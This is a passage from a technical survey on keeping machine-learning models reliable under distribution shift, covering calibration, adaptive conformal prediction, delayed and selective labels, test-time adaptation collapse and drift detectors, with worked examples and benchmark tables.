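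In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Since a disruption usually makes a task harder, it could turn underconfidence into overconfidence without any change in the model. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested a model from Google's Gemini family on questions about videos and found that removing two thirds of the frames changed the model's confidence only modestly.

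All the models in these studies stayed fixed during the test, so the results apply best to the first moments of a disruption, before an online model has had time to learn from it.

### Acting only above a threshold

Many systems act on their own when confidence is at least some threshold K and otherwise ask a person, as the sorting robot did with its threshold of 0.40. If confidence is well calibrated, K follows from the costs. Suppose that a wrong decision costs $50, a review costs $5 and the reviewer is always right. Acting with confidence p then costs 50 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than $5 when p is above 0.9. In general,

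K = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

This rule fails when a disruption makes the model poorly calibrated. If answers given with 95% confidence are now right only 60% of the time, each automatic decision costs $20 on average, but the system keeps making them to avoid reviews that cost $5.

What happens next depends on whether confidence rises or falls. Suppose the system receives 1,000 cases an hour and normally refers 50 of them to staff, who can review 100. If confidence drops and 400 cases an hour fall below the threshold for referral, the queue grows by 300 an hour. The staff can't keep up, but everyone can see that something is wrong, and the staff's 100 reviews an hour give the model new labels to learn from.

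If confidence stays high while accuracy on the 950 automatic cases falls to 70%, the system makes 285 errors an hour, but the queue looks normal. The model gets no labels for these errors unless the outcomes become known in some other way. It still gets labels for the 50 cases it refers, but it may learn little from them about the rest. The problem gets worse if the model also trains on its own confident guesses.

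Raising the threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, and shifts weaken that tendency. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) examined classifiers that decline their least confident cases, using artificial data, distorted photographs and cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, accuracy on the remaining cases fell further below what it would have been if the classifiers had declined wrong answers first. In the satellite study too, declining uncertain cases could not remove the confident errors.

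Choosing more carefully when to request labels also has limits. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), which studies the trade-off between prediction errors and label requests, describes a classic rule from 1994 under which the learner requests a label only when the classifiers consistent with all earlier labels disagree. This avoids unnecessary requests while the correct labels for given inputs stay the same. After concept drift, those classifiers may all agree on an answer that is no longer correct, in which case the learner doesn't request a label.

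A simple safeguard is for staff to review a random sample of automatic decisions, whatever the model's confidence. In the example, reviewing 2% of the 950 automatic cases means 19 reviews an hour. If the model's usual accuracy is, say, 95%, staff would normally find about one error an hour, and about six after the disruption. These reviews would also give the model labels for cases on which it is confidently wrong.

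### Adaptive conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors, rather than the model's own probabilities, to build a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. For a temperature forecast, the program collects recent forecast errors, finds the size that 90% of them did not exceed, and adds that margin on both sides of the next forecast. The interval has 90% coverage if old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A disruption violates this assumption because errors are typically larger after it than before.

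Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the margin after each outcome. Let α be the share of misses that the user accepts, say 0.1, and let α(t) be the value that the program uses at time t, so that its margin covers a share 1 − α(t) of past errors. The update is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t))

where error(t) is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value the researchers used, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

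The method guarantees the long-run frequency of misses for any sequence of data:

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)

The proof starts by adding up all the updates, which shows that α(T+1) − α(1) equals γ times the difference between the accepted and the actual number of misses. The value of α(t) can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, the interval includes every possible value and can't miss, so α(t) must rise. When it is above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α(t) must fall. Since α(t) stays in a narrow range, the difference in the number of misses is bounded too.

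With the values above and α(1) = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 forecasts, the share of misses must therefore be between about 8.2% and 11.8%. After 1,000 it could in principle be as high as 28%, and after 100 the bound rules nothing out. Too many misses matter more than too few, and the same proof limits them more tightly. The number of misses can never exceed 10% of the number of forecasts by more than 21.

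### Coverage just after a shift

Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so a margin of 1.64 degrees gives 90% coverage. A disruption then doubles the standard deviation to 2 degrees. The table shows the average path of the update, assuming the program keeps computing margins from errors recorded before the disruption.

| Forecasts since the shift | α(t) | Margin in degrees | Actual coverage |
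|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.64 | 59% |
| 37 | 0.050 | 1.96 | 67% |
| 69 | 0.020 | 2.33 | 76% |
| 86 | 0.010 | 2.58 | 80% |
| 99 | 0.005 | 2.81 | 84% |

Over the first 86 forecasts, the intervals miss about 27 times instead of nine. The guarantee allows this because it limits the total number of misses but not when they happen. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it applies only to average coverage over the stream. In the worst case, the program could miss 23 times in a row before α(t) fell below 0. From then on, it would satisfy the guarantee with intervals that are useless to a farmer because they include every temperature.

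A larger step size would shorten the bad period but make the intervals erratic. With a step size of γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower α(t) from 0.1 to below 0. If the program also replaces old errors with new ones, the margin grows faster than in the table, whatever the step size.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, with a target coverage of 90%. They examined 12 stocks and showed four on which a fixed α had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed close to 90% on all 12. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, and 20 misses in a row would lower such an average by only 3.6 points. In a second test, they predicted the 2020 US presidential vote in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. With a fixed α, coverage dropped sharply whenever the results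 reached a new time zone, while the adaptive version stayed near 90%, averaged over 300 counties. These results are good evidence that coverage recovers, but averages this long can't show how bad the first few predictions after a change were.

*Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) simulated an abrupt change and measured coverage over 100-step windows. The fixed methods recovered slowly. The adaptive ones restored coverage mainly by enlarging all their prediction sets, even for inputs that didn't need larger ones. The paper proposes adapting the sets to the kind of input instead.

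### Recent refinements

A constant step size does some harm even when nothing changes, because every outcome moves the margin. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much of this harm is unavoidable. Over 10,000 forecasts, ideal 90% intervals miss 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A program that must keep the total much closer to 1,000 has to widen its intervals when chance produces too many misses and narrow them when it produces too few, even though they were already right.

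Suppose a program must keep its long-run share of misses within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on every possible sequence. Gui and colleagues proved that for β up to ½, its accumulated coverage error on stable data can still grow as slowly as √T, the same rate as for ordinary conformal prediction. For larger β, the error must grow at least as fast as T^β. The constant-step method corresponds to β = 1, where this lower bound is highest. Step sizes that shrink over time make the intervals steadier, but once they have shrunk, the program would presumably react slowly to a disruption.

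Other refinements improve the errors the program uses to compute its margin. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) recalculates past predictions whenever new data arrive, so the old errors reflect the current model. Its intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) found in simulations that a model that kept learning gave narrower intervals than a pretrained model, and steadier coverage after abrupt changes.

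If engineers know in advance when a change will happen, such as the replacement of a sensor, the program can discard its old errors on that date. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) tested what happens if the announced change never comes. In 200 simulated streams of 1,000 steps, the version that discarded its old errors and the version that kept them both had a mean coverage of 90.01% after the announced date, so the false alarm had practically no effect on mean coverage.

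The update also needs to know whether each interval missed, which for a forecast 20 steps ahead is known only 20 steps later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) showed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that the delayed method then behaves like 20 separate copies of the ordinary one, each learning from every twentieth outcome. The worst case of 23 misses in a row becomes 460, unless new errors widen the margin first. In simulations where each forecast error resembled the previous one, the effect of a delay depended mostly on how long it was compared with how long that resemblance lasted. Once the delay was longer, past errors were little help in predicting the next one, and small step sizes usually worked best.

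When a system acts without human review, it may get no feedback on whether its prediction set contained the correct label, and then the basic update can't run. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies the case where the program receives the correct label only if its set contained it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) instead assumes that the program receives the label with a fixed probability, much like the random reviews above, and still obtains a coverage guarantee. Both methods require the labels they receive to be correct.

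## Learning when labels are late or missing

If each label arrives D examples late, an online model makes at least D predictions under new conditions before it can learn from any of their outcomes. In fraud detection, D can be very large because a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later, and some labels never arrive.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a bank scores 10,000 payments a day, and fraudsters start to make 20 a day with a new trick. The model misses all of them until it has trained on 50 labelled examples of the trick. With immediate labels, this takes two and a half days and 50 frauds get through. If labels take 30 days, the model scores 300,000 payments before the first label arrives, and 650 frauds get through. The delay adds 600 frauds, however many examples the model needs.

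If the fraudsters change their trick every 30 days, they abandon each one just as its labels start to arrive, so the model misses all 600 frauds every month instead of 50.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved general bounds with the same contrast. They measure regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the learner's total reward. Let f(n) be a bound on regret after n predictions without delay. If outcomes may follow any sequence, even one that an opponent chooses, a constant delay D changes the bound to

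(D + 1) × f(n / (D + 1))

If f(n) = √n, a delay of 99 raises the bound over 10,000 predictions from 100 to 1,000. As with delayed conformal prediction, the algorithm that achieves this bound amounts to using separate copies of the learner in turn. Here there are 100 copies, and each learns from a hundredth of the data.

If the outcomes are independent draws from an unchanging source, the delay adds to the regret rather than multiplying it. Old feedback is as informative as new, so the learner lacks only the outcomes that have not yet arrived. With two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bound in the same example rises from 100 to at most 199.

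When delays vary at random, the increase in regret depends on the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once. If the average delay is 100, the expected value of this maximum over 10,000 predictions is at most about 180, even if a few labels take far longer. Joulani and colleagues had matching lower bounds only for learners that find out what every possible action would have earned. Regret is a lenient standard after a disruption because it compares the learner with a single fixed strategy, which may itself do badly when the correct rule changes halfway through.

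A delay also prolongs a fault's effect on the model. After a technician repairs a thermometer, the model keeps training on the faulty readings for another D examples as their labels arrive. But if the engineers know when the fault began, they can delete the stored faulty inputs before their labels arrive, which isn't possible when labels are immediate.

### Selective labels

A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but never whether rejected ones would have, so the model's decisions determine which labels it gets. If a disruption makes a safe group of borrowers risky, their defaults eventually correct the model. But if a risky group becomes safe, the lender keeps rejecting its members and doesn't get the labels that would show they now repay.

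Selective labels distort measured performance too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default, and the model rejects 150 of them along with 100 applicants who would have repaid. Its recall, the share of defaulters it rejects, is 75%, and its specificity, the share of repayers it approves, is 87.5%. But the lender sees outcomes only for applicants the model approved, so measured recall is zero and measured specificity is 100%.

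The lender could approve a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise reject, and so learn the outcomes of 15 defaulters and 10 non-defaulters. Adding them to the records unweighted gives a recall of 15/65, or 23%. Counting each of them ten times, because each represents ten rejected applicants, gives the correct 75%. This method, called inverse-propensity weighting, is right on average but noisy, because a few extra defaulters in the sample also count ten times.

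### Estimating performance before the labels arrive

Prati and de Faria use the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels, after calibrating them on cases whose labels have arrived. If the model flags a payment and its calibrated probability of fraud is 0.8, the program counts 0.8 of a correct alarm and 0.2 of a false one. When the label arrives, the program subtracts these fractions and counts the actual outcome. If the label never arrives, the fractions stay in the totals but count for less as they age.

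In the lending example, 225 rejected applicants have no label. With a correct default probability of 0.6, they count as 135 defaulters and 90 non-defaulters, which gives the correct recall and specificity. The error in the count is the weighted sum of (true label − stored probability) over the cases without labels, so the method's accuracy depends on how well the probabilities are calibrated.

If the probability were 0.8 instead of 0.6, estimated recall would rise from 75% to 80%, but estimated precision, the share of rejected applicants who would really default, would rise from 60% to 78%. Precision changes more because it depends only on the rejected applicants, and nine tenths of them have no label.

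This is a serious weakness during a disruption, because the calibration also has to wait for labels. In the earlier example, where payments suddenly became mostly fraudulent, the program would keep counting pending ones as 95% legitimate until labels from after the change arrived. The method can correct for selective labels, but it can't detect concept drift any sooner. It also requires delays that are short compared with the memory length. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, a label that arrives 300 examples late has 5% of the weight of a fresh one, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the model's own predictions.

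### How accurate the estimates were

The researchers tested the method on 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, and on a stream of normal network connections and attacks. They had all the true labels but hid the labels of 90% of the flagged cases and, in some runs, delayed the rest by about 300 examples. The table gives the average error at the end of the stream, in percentage points. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

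| Stream | Estimate from | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, no delay | labelled cases only | −42.6 | +22.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Card fraud, no delay | labels and probabilities | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Card fraud, delayed | labelled cases only | −41.6 | +18.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Card fraud, delayed | labels and probabilities | −14.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
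| Network attacks, delayed | labelled cases only | −24.8 | +2.9 | 0.0 | −14.3 |
| Network attacks, delayed | labels and probabilities | −0.4 | −7.4 | −9.0 | −4.9 |

The method greatly improved the estimates of recall but only partly corrected those of the other measures. On the fraud stream, the F1 estimate was one point below the true value of about 1.4%, so it was too low by about two thirds. On the network stream, the estimates of precision and specificity were worse than those from labelled cases alone. In one run without delay, the calibrated probability of an attack averaged 0.862 for flagged cases without labels, although 96% of them were attacks. This gap accounts for nearly all of the error in precision. The labelled cases gave the right precision because they included a random tenth of all flagged cases.

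Inverse-propensity weighting had almost no error on either stream, with or without delay, but it used the exact chance of each label arriving, which the researchers knew because they had simulated it. In a smaller simulation, its recall estimates varied about five times as much as those of the calibrated method. Calibration was essential to that method because, with the model's raw scores, nearly every flagged payment counted as a correct alarm. The estimated F1 on the fraud stream was then 0.95, when the true value was 0.012.

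The correction can even make the recall estimate worse when one class gets its labels later than the other. In one simulation, labels took about 60 steps to arrive for positive cases and 5 for negative ones, and all of them eventually arrived. Recall calculated from the labelled cases was almost exactly right, while the corrected estimate was 5.5 points too high.

Tracking recall and specificity instead of a single score helped distinguish a change in the mix of cases from a damaged model. In another simulation, Prati and de Faria cut the share of positive cases from 50% to 5% without changing the classifier. F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36, while recall and specificity moved by less than a point. An alarm based on these two rates raised almost no extra false alarms when only the mix changed. It caught 86% of sudden 20-point drops in specificity but only 53% of equal drops in recall, because recall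 can be measured only on positive cases. It caught just 19% of the drops in recall when only about 25 positive cases arrived after the change.

These tests used fully labelled streams, so they don't show how well the alarm works with late labels. The wait for a confirmed example is even longer when the class is rare. If 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, a window must cover about 1,730 payments, plus those made during the labelling delay, to have a 95% chance of containing a confirmed fraud. Real frauds come in clusters, so the window would have to be longer.

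### Adapting without labels

Inputs keep arriving while labels are pending, and test-time adaptation uses them to adjust a deployed model without labels. Many methods build on the one that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed. It minimises the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. For each batch of inputs, the program takes four steps:

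1. It normalises the network's internal quantities with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, instead of those from training.
2. It makes the predictions and computes their entropy.
3. It computes how the entropy varies with the scale and shift that the network applies after each normalisation. These make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed.
4. It moves the scales and shifts a little in the direction that lowers the entropy, and uses the new values for the next batch.

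For a model with two classes, a score z and a predicted probability p, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the score is −z × p × (1 − p). A gradient step that lowers the entropy therefore moves the score further from zero. The formula does not include the true label, so the update strengthens whichever prediction the model already makes. Wang and colleagues expected this to help because confident predictions on distorted images were more often right than uncertain ones. If most predictions are right, strengthening all of them should on balance improve the network's features.

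The method worked well on distorted photographs. On ImageNet, the average error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% using new normalisation statistics alone. On the most heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images, the new statistics alone lowered the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the full method lowered it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the first step, which doesn't involve entropy.

The results on digits depended on the direction of the shift. When a network trained on photographs of house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, its error fell from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the error on house numbers rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. More than two thirds of that network's initial guesses were wrong, and the updates strengthened the wrong guesses as well as the right ones.

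### Collapse on long streams

Suppose fog makes cats look slightly more like dogs, and the network gives a cat a 55% chance of being a dog. The update raises this probability. Because all images share the same scales and shifts, the update also makes other cats, and then perhaps foxes, look slightly more like dogs to the network. Each wrong answer makes similar wrong answers more likely and more confident. The network may eventually predict the same few classes for every input. A network that answers "dog" with complete certainty every time has an entropy of zero, so the objective does not correct it.

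In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens on long streams. Each stream had 7.5 million images, ten times as many as earlier tests of this kind, and one distortion gradually gave way to the next. They adjusted the strength of the distortions to keep a frozen network's accuracy roughly constant throughout. They count a method as collapsed when it becomes less accurate than the frozen network. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

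| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step, but it still collapsed. ETA, which had seemed stable on the shorter streams, minimises entropy but skips predictions that are uncertain or too similar to earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. RDumb is ETA with a complete reset to the original network every 1,000 batches, and it had the highest accuracy at all three levels. Updating only the normalisation statistics never caused a collapse here, presumably because the program recomputed them for each batch and so carried no errors over.

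Resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On test distortions, its accuracy peaked after about 200 batches and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The reset interval made little difference to accuracy on a tuning set, which was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 batches and 46.4% with resets every 2,000. But resets don't guarantee an improvement over a frozen model. On the hard streams, one of the nine network designs tested, a Swin transformer, had an accuracy of 8.0% with resets and 9.3% when frozen.

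*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse when it ran three methods, including Tent, through 256 batches of distorted CIFAR-10 images. Tent's accuracy on one distortion was 74.4% at first and 76.4% when that distortion returned after 160 batches of others. But in the 2023 study, the streams had about 117,000 batches and 1,000 classes, and the frozen network was wrong most of the time. Adaptation can evidently be safe for a few hundred batches when most guesses are right, and still fail later.

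### Resets that depend on the predictions

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises periodic resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one and a single interval is unlikely to suit every case. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset the network only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, their program averages the scores of all images, converts the averages into probabilities and measures how concentrated these are. If the concentration exceeds its running average, the program resets the layers nearest the output, including more layers when the excess is larger. It also pulls parameters that mattered earlier back towards their accumulated averages, so a reset loses less of what the network has learned.

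They compared it with other methods on the same kind of long streams. ROID, the strongest basic method, mixes some of the original weights into the current ones as it adapts. PALM dates from 2025.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| PALM | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with triggered resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

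Periodic resets are thus no longer the best method, though they are still within three points of it on the easy and medium streams. Triggered resets also beat periodic ones on the hard streams when the distortions lasted for random periods. They raised ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%, while periodic resets lowered it slightly, to 16.0%. However, Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of one hard stream, which may have favoured their method on such streams. Results also seem to depend on implementation details, since EATA scored 8.7% on the hard streams in 2023 and 0.8% in this study.

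Predictions can also concentrate on a few classes because the inputs do. A model that receives an hour of video from a car park should mostly predict cars. The running average allows for a lasting imbalance, and in one experiment extra resets triggered by false alarms improved accuracy. But according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), small batches and highly correlated streams increase the risk of collapse. Many real cameras and sensors produce such data.

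Many methods protect the adapting model by keeping it close to the original network, which helps only if that network is still reliable. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) loosens this constraint when the original network's predictions become nearly uniform. Added to triggered resets, this improved accuracy by about one point on an older network and half a point on a newer one. It doesn't help when the original network is confidently wrong. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) keeps the network frozen and adjusts its outputs without gradient updates, using information accumulated from the stream.

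### When to leave the model frozen

Label-free updating can help when the inputs have changed but their relation to the labels has not, as with fog, noise or a new camera. After concept drift, when that relation has changed, unlabelled inputs may contain no information about the new relation, and minimising entropy then only makes the model more confident in the old one. Label-free updating also cannot correct for a stuck sensor.

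Low initial accuracy is a warning sign, but a network that starts low can still improve. The handwriting network started at 29% on house numbers and got worse, while the network on the hard streams started at 1.3% and reached 22%. This is probably because distortions mostly shift internal quantities that new statistics can correct, whereas photographs of house numbers may require features that a network trained on handwriting never learned.

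A cautious operator could therefore start by updating only the normalisation statistics, if the batches are large and varied. Entropy minimisation is worth adding if the frozen model is too inaccurate to use and the program can reset the adapted model. If the frozen model is still good enough, or if each batch contains only a few similar inputs, a possible gain of a few points of accuracy hardly justifies the risk of collapse.

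Even a few labels that arrive promptly make the choice between the adapted model and a frozen copy much safer. Suppose staff label 200 random cases and score both models on them. If only the adapted model is right on 30 cases and only the frozen one is right on 10, adaptation has raised accuracy by an estimated 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.

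## Detecting a disruption and deciding whether to learn from it

Comparing an adapted model with a frozen copy is only worthwhile once someone suspects a disruption. Drift detectors can flag possible disruptions automatically. The most common ones record a 1 for each wrong answer the model gives and a 0 for each right one, and raise an alarm when errors become more frequent than chance can easily explain. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, so someone still has to decide whether the model should learn from the new examples.

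### Three ways to watch an error rate

Suppose a model gets 10% of its first 1,000 examples wrong, and a disruption then raises its error rate to 30%. The calculations below ignore random fluctuation around these rates.

DDM, the Drift Detection Method of 2004, compares the error rate with its own best past level. After t examples it computes the error rate p so far and the standard deviation

s = √(p(1 − p)/t)

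It stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and declares a drift at p_min + 3 × s_min. Khan and Sadaoui give the same two limits for RDDM, a later variant.

In the example, p_min is 0.10 and s_min is 0.0095, so the warning limit is 0.119 and the drift limit is 0.128. The warning comes 49 examples after the disruption and the drift alarm after 104. Many systems then rebuild the model from the examples stored since the warning, about 55 in this case. If the disruption comes after 10,000 normal examples instead of 1,000, DDM takes 308 examples to signal a drift, because it averages the new errors with a longer record of low error. RDDM discards old examples to avoid this delay.

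The Page-Hinkley test, which goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, adds up deviations from the usual error rate:

m(t) = Σ (x(i) − x̄ − δ)

Here x(i) is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, x̄ is the usual error rate, and δ is a small tolerance. The test raises an alarm when m(t) exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. Many programs use a running average for x̄, but a fixed value of 0.10 is simpler. With δ = 0.005, the sum falls by an average of 0.005 per example before the disruption and rises by an average of 0.195 per example after it.

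Raising the threshold delays the alarm but makes false alarms rarer. The table gives approximate figures for this stream, with the delay counted from a moment when the sum is at its lowest.

| Threshold λ | Examples until the alarm | Examples between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 100 | 11,000 |
| 50 | 260 | 400,000 |

The delay grows in proportion to λ, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Waiting five times as long reduces false alarms by a factor of more than 200. The tolerance also matters. With δ = 0.1 and λ = 5, the test again takes about 50 examples to detect the disruption, but more than 10,000 pass between false alarms. However, with this tolerance the sum would keep falling if the error rate rose only to 15%, so the test would detect that change only by chance.

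ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing") keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the parts contain n₀ and n₁ results, it declares a drift when their error rates differ by more than

ε = √(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ))

where n is the length of the whole window and δ is now the accepted risk of a false alarm. The formula comes from the same bound as the splitting rule of Hoeffding trees. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part, and as long as nothing changes the window keeps growing.

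With δ = 0.002, ADWIN detects the disruption after 226 examples, later than DDM. But after 10,000 normal examples it takes 215, so a long stable period doesn't slow it down. Small changes take far longer to confirm. A rise from 10% to 15% after 10,000 normal examples would take about 5,300 more examples to confirm.

All three calculations assume that the error rate stays at 30%, but an online model keeps learning, which can lower it. If the error rate is back at 10% after 69 examples, DDM issues a warning but never declares a drift, and neither ADWIN nor Page-Hinkley with λ = 20 raises an alarm. Missing a drift does little harm if the model recovers that quickly, but missing a fault can be worse, because the model may have recovered by learning from false data.

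### How detectors perform in tests

To score a detector, researchers need to know when the drift began, so *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* inserts drifts into real data. It first shuffles each of seven datasets, including electricity prices, weather records and gas sensor readings, to remove any existing drift. Then, from a random point in the second half of the dataset, it makes one of four changes: it drops many examples of one class, gives one class a different label, rearranges the input features, or drops every example in which a certain feature is above its median.

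The researchers ran each combination 50 times with a Hoeffding tree that kept learning throughout. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of examples of the drift, which ranged from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. They tuned each detector on the other six datasets, since a detector tuned on its own test data would look better than it is. The table gives F1 scores for abrupt drifts. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts the detector caught.

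| Detector | Rarer class | Relabelled class | Rearranged features | Filtered feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| ADWIN | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| SEED | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| GMA | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

SEED and STEPD, which also compare older with newer errors, were the most consistent. ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs. It detected nearly every rearrangement of the features but no relabelling, because relabelling leaves the inputs unchanged. GMA detected almost all drifts of every kind, but 92% to 95% of its alarms were false.

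For abrupt relabelling, ADWIN's recall was 47%, DDM's 21% and Page-Hinkley's 7%. Gradual drifts were generally even harder to detect. The scores were poor partly because the drifts were often small. If the relabelled class makes up a tenth of the data, the error rate rises by at most ten percentage points, and the tree starts to correct the new errors immediately.

The results also depend heavily on the model whose errors the detector monitors. On the electricity data with one class relabelled, Page-Hinkley scored 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, an ensemble method, while ADWIN scored 0.19 and 0.68 respectively. Page-Hinkley did as well as STEPD with OzaBoost, although the paper attributes its poor results to fundamental limitations. The benchmark assumes that every label arrives immediately, and shuffling removes the runs of similar cases that occur in real streams. Since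 errors in such streams tend to cluster, false alarms may be even more common in practice.

Khan and Sadaoui scored detectors by the performance of a classifier that retrains after each alarm. They used six artificial streams of 40,000 examples, each with three drifts, and two real streams. Among the detectors that apply control limits to the error rate, FTDD, which uses an exact statistical test for small samples, did best on abrupt artificial drifts and worst on the real data. EWMA, which tracks a fading average of the errors, and EDDM, which tracks the distance between successive errors, were more reliable overall. Replacing a simple classifier with a Hoeffding tree raised performance across these detectors, so improving the model may help more than searching for the best detector.

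A detector can also monitor something other than errors. *NOMAD*, the system that chooses among faster and slower models for each event, forecasts how common each class will be. It applies Page-Hinkley to the surprisal of each event, −ln(forecast probability of the class that occurred). In one test, the mix of classes changed abruptly at event 5,000 of 10,000. The detector raised an alarm within about 200 events, similar to the 150 to 250 it took when the system started with a wrong estimate. NOMAD then re-estimated the class frequencies from the last 1,000 events, and processing time per event returned to its normal 5.3 milliseconds within 500 events of the change. Without this re-estimation, it stayed at 7.4 milliseconds.

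Over the rest of the stream, the change added 10.5 seconds of computing time without adaptation and 2.6 seconds with it. The second figure seems too high, because 500 events at an extra 2.1 milliseconds each would add only about one second. The delays fit the theory better. They rose roughly in proportion to λ, from 140–180 events on most datasets at λ = 100 to 310–450 at λ = 250.

During this recovery, the system re-estimated only how common each class was, and the classifiers learned nothing. Estimating class frequencies takes far fewer examples than learning a new rule, so the recovery time doesn't show how long a model needs after concept drift. The system also seems to record its own prediction as the class of each event, not a confirmed label. If a fault made the classifiers label every network connection an attack, the system would raise its estimate of how common attacks are. According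 to the paper, the system does not yet adapt when the models themselves get worse.

### Is drift detection the right goal?

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that drift detection is ill-posed. A detector compares samples from two stretches of the stream, and the result depends on where those stretches begin and end. In their example, the average of a quantity rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting this period in the middle gives two halves with averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, so the measured change is about 5 when the real one is 10. Splitting it near either end gives an accurate estimate for that end and a poor one for the other. Choosing the right split would require already knowing the distributions being compared.

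They also argue that in practice nobody can usually check whether an alarm was right. Researchers often take improved accuracy after an alarm as evidence that a drift occurred, but retraining on recent data can help even when there was no drift. Detectors that raise more alarms tend to do better up to a point, apparently because they cause more frequent retraining.

To test how much detectors contribute, the researchers ran 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams. Detectors helped simple models: adding DDM improved the median rank of a naive Bayes classifier from 17 to 14, and that of a Hoeffding tree from 13 to 9. But resetting naive Bayes at fixed intervals gave it a rank of 12, and the choice of classifier mattered more than either DDM or resets. An ordinary random forest, a collection of decision trees, reached rank 3 when periodically retrained on all past data. The Adaptive Random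 Forest, which has built-in detectors, had the best median rank, 2.

The adaptive forest had the advantage of updating after every example. When the researchers let it and another online forest update only when the ordinary forests did, an ordinary forest was the most accurate on all 11 streams. The most accurate forest was trained on all past data for eight streams and on only the latest block for the other three.

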